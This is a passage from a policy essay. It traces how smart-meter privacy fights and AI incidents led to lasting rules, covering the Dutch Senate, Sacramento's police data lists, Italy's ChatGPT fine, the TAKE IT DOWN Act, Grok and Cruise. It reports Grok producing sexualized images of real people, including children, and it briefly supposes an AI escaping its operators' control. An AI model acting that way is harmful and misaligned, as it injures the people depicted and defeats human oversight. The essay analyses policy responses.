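In all eight places the authorities responded by letting customers opt out, though Hess had picked the seven states because they had opt-out rules. The study is more useful on how the opt-outs came about. Vermont's legislature passed a law, utilities offered opt-outs in Michigan and British Columbia, and state utility commissions acted in the other five states. Nine more states were considering opt-outs by late 2013.

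Local governments often acted before state authorities did. In California, four counties, nine cities and a tribal community declared smart meters illegal, and more than 30 other cities and towns asked the utilities to stop installing them. The bans had doubtful legal force, since a state commission regulates the large utilities, but they put pressure on the commission, which approved an opt-out in 2012.

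British Columbia's utility, BC Hydro, resisted opt-outs for longer. It ignored a 2011 vote by the province's municipalities for a moratorium, and told customers who had locked up their old meters that it would break the locks. In January 2013 it agreed not to install the remaining 85,000 meters without the homeowners' permission. By then it had installed 1.7 million, about 95 percent of the planned total, and it refused to remove any.

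### What refusing costs, and how many refuse

A customer who refuses a smart meter keeps the old one or gets a digital meter that does not transmit. Utilities argued that these customers should pay for the extra work, such as sending someone to read the meter, and most regulators agreed. Hess gives the following fees and refusal rates for 2012 and 2013:

| State | Fees | Cost in the first year | Customers refusing |
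|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | $40, then $12 a month | $184 | 1 percent |
| Nevada | $53, then $9 a month | $161 | Under 1 percent |
| Vermont | None | $0 | 4 percent |

Nevada's figure counts customers who had asked to postpone installation. In Maryland, where customers could postpone it for free, about 3 percent did. These few figures suggest that a fee discourages most people who would otherwise refuse, although the states also differed in other ways. The highest rate Hess reports, 18.3 percent, comes from one part of British Columbia after the long fight with BC Hydro.

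California charged customers $75 to opt out of a smart meter and then $10 a month. In 2014 the state's utility commission kept these fees but limited the monthly charge to three years. In Oregon, Portland General Electric charged $51 a month, while the city of Ashland charged nothing. Some Californians complained that the utility made them wait at home all day for a meter reader who never came.

The opt-outs hardly slowed installation. US utilities had about 52 million smart meters in 2013 and about 119 million in 2022, or roughly 72 percent of electricity meters, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. *Data privacy and residential smart meters* (Lee and Hess, 2021) reports that more than 83 percent of customers in Canada had a smart meter by 2018. It also found that opt-out rates are generally low.

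### The Dutch Senate blocks compulsory meters

The Dutch government also began with compulsory meters, but objectors there got the rules changed for everyone. In January 2008 it sent parliament the first of two bills to put a smart meter in every home, partly to carry out a European directive on saving energy. The meters would send electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour to local network companies, which would pass them on to energy suppliers. The suppliers would show customers their usage. The network companies would also be able to cut off a household's power remotely.

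The bills made it an offense to refuse a meter, with a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. The European directive called for meters that showed people how much energy they were using, but it did not specify how detailed the readings should be or require households to accept the meters.

The Dutch data protection authority advised in June 2008 that the proposal broke the country's data protection law. The minister of economic affairs changed it so that suppliers would need a customer's explicit consent for the hourly and quarter-hourly readings but would still get daily readings without asking. The authority was satisfied, and the lower house passed both bills in July with little further discussion of privacy.

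The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied and commissioned a study from Cuijpers and Koops, two legal scholars at Tilburg University. They therefore took part in the case they describe, and their side won, though their account cites the parliamentary record throughout.

The study, published in October 2008, examined whether the bills were compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention protects private life, family life and the home, which is more than data protection law covers. A government may intrude on them only if the intrusion is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and that no milder measure would do.

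Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the government had not shown this for the detailed readings, the daily readings or the compulsory installation. If the purpose was to save energy, a home display could show people their consumption without sending readings out of the house. They also wanted evidence that energy fraud was common enough to justify a remote switch in every home.

Members of the Dutch Senate, the upper house, took up these arguments in the spring of 2009. The prison sentence especially alarmed them. The minister promised to deal with refusals "in a practical way" but would not rule out prosecutions. On April 7 the Senate declined to accept the bills unless the government changed them. The Senate cannot amend a bill, but it can get the minister to introduce a second bill that corrects the first by threatening to reject it.

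The government introduced the corrections in 2010, and the Senate passed the whole package in February 2011. Dutch households then had four choices:

- They could keep the old meter.
- They could take a smart meter and have the network company stop reading it remotely.
- They could take a smart meter with standard readings: once a year for the bill, once every two months for an overview of consumption, and when they moved or changed supplier. The network company could also take readings it needed for technical or legal reasons.
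- They could consent to more detailed readings, and withdraw that consent at any time without penalty.

Cuijpers and Koops attribute the government's defeat mainly to detailed readings and compulsory installation. They also blame "function creep", the gradual addition of new purposes. A device meant to help people save energy had also become a tool for catching fraud and cutting off power, and each addition made it harder to argue that all the functions together were necessary.

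They wrote before the large-scale installation, so they could not report how many households later refused. They feared the government would pressure unwilling households if too many refused, because European law set a target of smart meters for 80 percent of consumers wherever the benefits outweighed the costs. Ten years after the law passed, Lee and Hess still listed the Netherlands among the places where people could opt out, so the right to refuse counts as a lasting rule under the five-year test.

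The default reading schedule matters more than the right to opt out, because it protects people who never considered the choice. A household that did nothing shared a handful of readings a year in the Netherlands and one every hour in California.

### Rules on what utilities do with the data

In 2010 California became the first state with privacy standards for smart meter data, two years before its utility commission approved an opt-out. The statute bars both investor-owned and publicly owned utilities from sharing customers' consumption data with commercial third parties without the customer's consent. The commission added detailed rules for the large investor-owned utilities in 2011, and in 2013 the legislature extended the consent requirement to other businesses that handle the data.

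Researchers and local governments often want figures for a whole neighborhood, which can be shared without exposing anyone. In 2014, California's commission adopted the "15/15 rule", which lets a utility release a combined total only if it covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15 percent of it. If one house on a street of 20 heats a swimming pool and uses a fifth of the electricity, the utility cannot release the street's total, because it would reveal too much about that house.

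Colorado and Illinois adopted similar rules. New York decided that the 15/15 rule was too strict for whole-building totals and required only four customers, with none using more than half of the total.

Lee and Hess compared the rules in four European countries, Canada and the United States, using 157 articles and reports. They looked most closely at Ontario and California.

| Place | Usual interval for household readings | Can a household refuse? |
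|---|---|---|
| France | 30 minutes | Removal takes a court order |
| Netherlands | Monthly; more often with consent | Yes |
| Norway | 30 minutes | No |
| Britain | Up to every 30 minutes | Yes |
| Canada | 15 minutes | Yes, in British Columbia and Quebec |
| California | Hourly | Yes, for a fee |

All four European countries applied the same data protection law, the GDPR, but had very different rules on meters. Norway made the meters compulsory and sent the readings to a central company, Elhub, which stored three years of them under each customer's national identification number. The Dutch had the least intrusive standard readings because of the fight in their Senate, which took place years before the GDPR.

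Lee and Hess found more agreement on sharing. The four European countries, Canada and California all prohibited utilities from selling or sharing consumption data without consent, with some exceptions. They noted that utilities usually ask customers to opt in to programs that need frequent readings, such as prices that change during the day. They think this is a better way to protect privacy than limiting everyone's readings, because some of these programs help the grid use more renewable energy. They also recommend a separate agency with the power to do more than issue warnings. They compared the written rules but did not test whether utilities followed them.

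### Naperville

Naperville, Illinois, owns its electric utility, so the Fourth Amendment applies to its meter readings, unlike those of a private company. The city replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. A group of residents sued.

In August 2018 the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* that collecting smart meter readings was a search. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that police need a warrant to scan a house with a heat-sensing device, and the Seventh Circuit reasoned that meter data can reveal at least as much about what happens inside a home. This part of the ruling favored privacy more than most license plate reader decisions, largely because courts protect privacy more strongly in the home than on the road.

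The residents still lost. The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and the judges found this one reasonable because the city was collecting the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. They warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easy access to the data. They also said Naperville could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a real chance to consent.

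The ruling set a limit but changed nothing in Naperville, where the meters stayed. It makes police access the most likely reason for a future court to intervene.

### Sacramento's lists for the police

Police access was already routine in Sacramento, California. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a public utility whose 650,000 customers have no practical alternative. For more than a decade, police looking for indoor cannabis farms, whose lamps use a lot of power, asked SMUD several times a year for lists of homes with high electricity use in particular zip codes. SMUD's staff also searched hourly readings for suspicious patterns. The utility gave police more than 33,000 tips, according to EFF, whose lawyers represented the people who sued.

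High electricity use has many innocent causes. Alfonso Nguyen, who lives with his elderly mother, told EFF that sheriff's deputies had come to his home twice. The first time, a deputy pushed Nguyen's wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. The second time, deputies said SMUD had reported high use and accused Nguyen of growing marijuana. Nguyen says nobody in the home has ever grown it.

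The city fined property owners nearly $100 million over two years for growing cannabis, and more than 85 percent of the fines fell on owners of Asian descent, according to EFF. EFF also alleged that a police official removed the non-Asian names from one list before passing it on. In a court filing, SMUD (2025) denied reducing any list to "Asian sounding names" and argued that the plaintiffs had all but dropped the discrimination claim. Both accounts may be accurate, because EFF accused a police official, not SMUD, of removing the names.

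The Asian American Liberation Network, a local advocacy group, and a customer named Khurshid Khoja sued SMUD and the city in September 2022, and Nguyen joined the lawsuit later. The case depended largely on the phrase "ongoing investigation", because California law allows a utility to give customer data to police for that purpose. SMUD had printed the phrase on its own request form, so an officer could claim an investigation without having one.

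Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled in November 2025 that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, with no report of a crime, were not an ongoing investigation, and that SMUD had violated the 2010 statute. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) followed on January 8. Chang rejected all the claims against the city and its police chief, and the claim that the program was an illegal search under the state constitution. The advocacy group had no standing to sue, so only Nguyen and Khoja won.

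EFF thinks the judge got the constitutional question wrong, because SMUD had searched detailed meter data at the police's request. The statute was enough to end the practice, but a constitutional ruling would have been harder for the legislature to undo and might have bound the police as well as the utility.

Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code "in the absence of an 'ongoing investigation'" and to report on its compliance within 60 days. Police can still ask about a particular house that they have reason to suspect. The order does not bind other utilities, although EFF hopes they will follow it.

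Enforcing the statute was expensive. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) describes more than four years of unpaid work, nearly 100,000 pages of documents and seven depositions of witnesses. In March, the lawyers asked the court to order SMUD to pay about $2.09 million in fees. California courts can award fees to people who enforce an important public right. San Diego's surveillance ordinance caps such fees at $15,000, which would have covered about 1 percent of the $1.38 million the lawyers calculated before asking for a higher rate.

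California's statute counts as a lasting rule because it has been in force for more than 15 years and a court has now applied it. But for most of that time, one of the state's largest public utilities did not follow it. The state's law on license plate readers has a similar history. In both cases, the agencies that broke the law held the records that would have proved the violations, and outsiders had to sue to make them stop.

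### Protecting the objectors or removing them

An opt-out protects a household's privacy. If the utility learns only a monthly total, nobody can work out from it when the family gets up. Opting out does less for people who fear the radio signals, because their neighbors' meters keep transmitting. For this reason, Hess expected opt-outs to calm the privacy objections more than the health ones.

Hess argues that once people can refuse a smart meter, the question becomes one of consumer choice, like whether to have Wi-Fi at home, and some opponents lose interest. Others make new demands. In Maine they wanted the opt-out to be free, and they backed a bill to bring back the old meters. Californians complained about fees and missed appointments. Free opt-outs would not have limited what utilities do with the readings of the 96 to 99 percent of customers who kept their smart meters.

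The evidence therefore leans toward removal. Regulators gave way to the small group most likely to keep protesting, and installation continued at about the same pace. They didn't necessarily act in bad faith, since many customers had no objection and a few people's fears about health were a poor reason to deny everyone else faster repairs and cheaper electricity at night. But the opt-out left most customers' privacy to other rules, which fewer people were still campaigning for.

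A jurisdiction can adopt both opt-outs and data rules. California had its data statute before its opt-out, and the Dutch Senate won limits on standard readings along with the right to refuse. Unlike most American protesters, the Dutch objectors could still stop the program. Objectors in British Columbia could no longer ask for much, because the utility offered a choice only after installing 95 percent of the meters.

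An opt-out does little when the main danger is data sharing, as the Sacramento case shows. A customer who kept an old meter would have had no hourly readings for SMUD to study. But police also asked for homes with high monthly totals, which the utility needs for billing.

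## What AI incidents have produced so far

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm or nearly does. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass audience, came out in November 2022, so a rule made in response to an incident involving it cannot reach its fifth year before 2028. But a response can fail the test much sooner, and several have.

| Incident | First response | Binding result | Latest position |
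|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leaks conversation titles, March 2023 | Italian order; OpenAI withdraws for four weeks | €15 million fine, 2024 | Annulled, March 2026 |
| Fake nudes of Texas schoolgirls, October 2023 | Slow removal by the platform | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | In force; too early to say |
| Grok undresses people in photos, winter 2025–26 | Temporary blocks in three countries | Minnesota ban, May 2026 | On hold in October 2026 |
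| Teenagers' deaths after long use of chatbots, 2024–25 | Lawsuits; new age limits | California law, October 2025 | In force; too early to say |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | California suspends permits | Fines | Service closed, December 2024 |
| Waymo cars enter a closed freeway, 2026 | California bars them from freeways; Waymo pauses | None beyond the bar | City service continues |

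### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice of April 12, lists the conditions for lifting its order blocking ChatGPT. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people correct or delete false statements about themselves, and let people who had never used ChatGPT object to training on their data. It also had to start asking users their age immediately and, by the end of September, introduce checks to keep out children under 13. ChatGPT returned on April 28 with a clearer privacy notice and new opt-out rights, DW reported. The block was temporary,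 but the regulator got changes to the product within a month, without a new law.

The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It accused the company of failing to report the leak, training on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, giving users an inadequate privacy notice, lacking age checks, and never running a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered in April 2023. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

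The case depended on OpenAI's base in Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for services it offers across the EU. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on February 15, 2024, twenty days after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the EU's data protection regulators, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision.

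The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations. It had sent the continuing ones to Ireland and kept those that had already ended, such as the unreported leak. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the Court of Rome's reasoning unpersuasive. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, they warn that Ireland may have no power over what OpenAI did before it had an Irish base, in which case no regulator could punish its conduct during the launch. ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, however, assumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. The scholars' warning is most convincing for the leak, because OpenAI's 72-hour deadline to report it passed a day before the Irish subsidiary existed. In June 2026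 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

Clearview AI has avoided Italy's €20 million fine by staying out of the EU. OpenAI escaped its Italian fine by establishing itself there, but it wanted to keep its European users and had to post a guarantee for the full amount while it appealed. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could have collected that money if it had won.

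### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used an app to make such images of several 14-year-old classmates and spread them on Snapchat. The family of one of the girls, Elliston Berry, tried for months to have them removed, until Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, nineteen months after the incident. Meta and Snap supported the bill, so it did not face the organized opposition that slowed the privacy laws Priscilla Regan studied.

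The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC began enforcing the removal requirement on May 19, 2026. The week before, the FTC wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). Violations carry civil penalties of $53,088 each, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC has also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from a person in a photo, that they seem to lack a process for removal requests.

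The act is binding, and prosecutors obtained the first conviction under its criminal part in Ohio in April 2026. Its weaknesses are familiar from surveillance law. Victims cannot sue a platform under it, so the removal rule depends on whether one agency chooses to enforce it. The act also punishes people who publish an image and platforms that leave it up, but not companies whose tools make it. The EFF had warned that platforms would take down lawful material to avoid fines.

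### Grok and the Minnesota ban

The gap in the rules on tools became obvious before the removal rule took effect. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some of children.

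Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the second week of January 2026, and the Philippines followed. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Like Italy's, these blocks were temporary, and all three countries had lifted them by early February.

Britain's communications regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January. In February Britain brought into force an offence of creating such images, which it could do quickly because Parliament had passed the law the year before. In May EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act.

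Minnesota legislators had also introduced their bill before the scandal, in 2025. It became law on May 7, 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the law was the first in the country to ban nudification technology on websites and apps. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can seek damages, according to CBS News.

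xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on July 31 and again on September 4, reasoning that a company in real danger of irreparable harm would have acted sooner. By then Grok had already changed in Minnesota, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The judge had not ruled on whether the law violates the Constitution, and Gizmodo quoted Frank's description of those issues as "complex".

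In early October, a federal appeals court put the ban on hold after two months in force, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun the apps but had already argued that legislators wrote the ban so broadly that it was "pretty clearly unconstitutional". The near-unanimous vote may have contributed to the broad wording, since a bill that hardly anyone opposes gets less scrutiny. The court's order is temporary and does not settle whether Masnick is right.

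### Teenagers' deaths and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had hired the company's founders. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

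OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products before a court ordered them to. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI announced in October that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The companies can reverse these decisions at any time, as Ring did with its policy on police requests for doorbell video. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. Unlike Robert Williams's settlement in Detroit and the ACLU's with Clearview, these agreements put no rules of conduct on the public record for outsiders to check.

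If there is a lasting result, it will probably be California's SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them the chatbot is not human, repeat this at least every three hours with a suggestion to take a break, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is higher.

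Experience with Illinois's biometric law suggests that the right to sue will probably be the most important part of California's SB 243. But a chatbot company's duties to minors apply only if it knows that a user is a minor, so it has little reason to find out. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits, and some child safety groups withdrew their support. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots unless the company could show that certain harms were not foreseeable.

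Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, used existing law in July 2026 to fine Character.AI's owner €158,000 for faults that included its age checks and its protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. It also faulted the company for appointing an EU representative late. Only companies without an EU base need one, which probably explains why the Garante could still act alone.

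### Driverless cars

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

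Cruise paid $112,500 to a California commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false crash report. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, so Cruise's loss of permits and public trust mattered far more than the fines.

The regulators relied on rules they already had. California has required permits for testing driverless cars since 2014, under a law that Google, then the leading developer, had supported. A federal order from 2021 requires companies to report crashes. The permit system is binding, more than five years old and has no easy substitute, since a company cannot carry passengers in driverless cars without permission. It is the clearest lasting rule in the table's six cases, although no scandal produced it. A smaller rule, added by a 2024 state law,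 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

California used its authority over driverless cars again on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo, Cruise's former rival, from running them on freeways. Several Waymo cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

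A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, which makes a freeway-only ban easier to defend than a full suspension. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The company's halt is temporary, and so is the state's unless it becomes a permanent condition of the permit.

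### How often incidents lead to rules

Famous cases like these overstate how often incidents lead to new rules. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classified the responses of people and organizations to 1,060 AI incidents. New or revised laws and policies followed 79 of them (7.45 percent). Technical changes to the AI system followed 112, and the companies themselves made nearly all of these changes.

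The rate for legislation must be lower than one in 13, because the 79 include companies' internal policies, such as the Dutch version of its privacy policy that TikTok issued after users complained. But laws take years, so a count made in 2025 would miss any that recent incidents may still produce. It is also hard to credit a law to one incident when it follows a dozen similar ones.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts responses to AI incidents into categories. Two sets of labels agreed on almost 99 percent of 300 items about whether a response was a regulatory, policy or legal mandate. Researchers can therefore recognize a legal response fairly reliably when there is a record of one, but the records are incomplete. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.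 It describes these as publicly visible failures, not a complete census, and does not treat missing evidence of a response as proof that nobody responded.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the reported risk from driverless car incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events (fatal crashes, regulatory actions, company decisions and new deployments). The changes after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and two sets of federal guidelines, for example, were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The study suggests that companies often stop their cars so soon after a death that the following six months include both the shock and the response. Uber, for instance, suspended testing soon after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

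The study did find clear effects for deepfakes, which it attributes to new image generators that arrived without comparable restraint by the industry. It explains the difference by noting that a few identifiable companies control driverless cars, while anonymous users make deepfakes. This is plausible and fits how quickly California acted against Cruise. But the study measures reported incidents, not laws, and with 17 events it could easily miss a moderate effect.

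### What has weakened state AI laws

Most American rules on AI come from the states, and the federal government has tried to block them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill.

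On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration still needed a judge or Congress to do so. The order called for a federal bill that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, so California's chatbot law may be safer.

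In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case. On April 27, a judge barred the state from punishing any violation that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after that ruling, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). In May, before the original law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that starts in 2027.

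Governors have also weakened AI bills without federal involvement. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

### Where the comparison with surveillance is weak

Public bodies buy most of the surveillance tools that caused these controversies, so residents can press their councils to drop them, as San Diego residents did with license plate readers. A council can't cancel its residents' chatbot subscriptions, so the closer precedents for AI are laws on private companies, such as Illinois's biometric act and the video rental law. The California legislature took a similar approach to chatbots.

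The difference is smaller where an AI product needs public permission, as driverless cars do, or where a government is the customer. It is larger for AI models that anyone can download. A regulator can order xAI to change Grok, but it has no company to order when somebody makes deepfakes at home with a free model. Few surveillance systems raise this problem, because something like a national camera network needs an operator.

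Another difficulty is that some feared harms have no identifiable victim before they happen. Robert Williams could describe his arrest to legislators, and Megan Garcia could testify about her son. Nobody can yet speak as the victim of an epidemic that a criminal started with AI's help, or of an AI system that escaped its operators' control. Courts are little help because a plaintiff must usually show an actual or imminent injury, the requirement that defeated the 2013 challenge to Section 702. Congress stopped Total Information Awareness even though hardly anyone could point to a personal injury, but that project had far fewer defenders than today's AI companies do.

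The most serious weakness of making rules after a scandal is the delay. Surveillance harms build up, so a rule passed years after the first wrongful arrest still protects other people from similar arrests. But if the first severe AI incident killed a great many people or could not be undone, a law passed two years later would be too late to prevent that harm.

A shock on that scale could also produce a bad law quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the government later relied on it to collect phone records in bulk. Legislators who act in a panic may grant whatever powers officials already want, unless somebody has a better draft ready, as advocates did before the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

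### The case that incidents are still the likeliest route

Rules on AI may still come mainly in response to incidents. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and SB 243 each followed harm to a child whose name legislators knew, and the federal act passed almost unanimously in a Congress that agreed on little else about technology. Only about one incident in 13 was found to lead to a new law or policy, but most laws could still be responses to incidents.

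Smaller incidents may also be useful warnings of larger ones. A chatbot's failure to respond properly to a suicidal teenager is evidence of how well its maker tests and monitors it, and a rule requiring better procedures could help with other dangers. How far this carries over is uncertain, since a company could become very good at handling distressed users and still learn little about preventing its chatbot from helping with weapons.

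The strongest counterevidence is that lawmakers drafted some AI laws without waiting for a disaster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A year earlier he had vetoed a tougher bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes.
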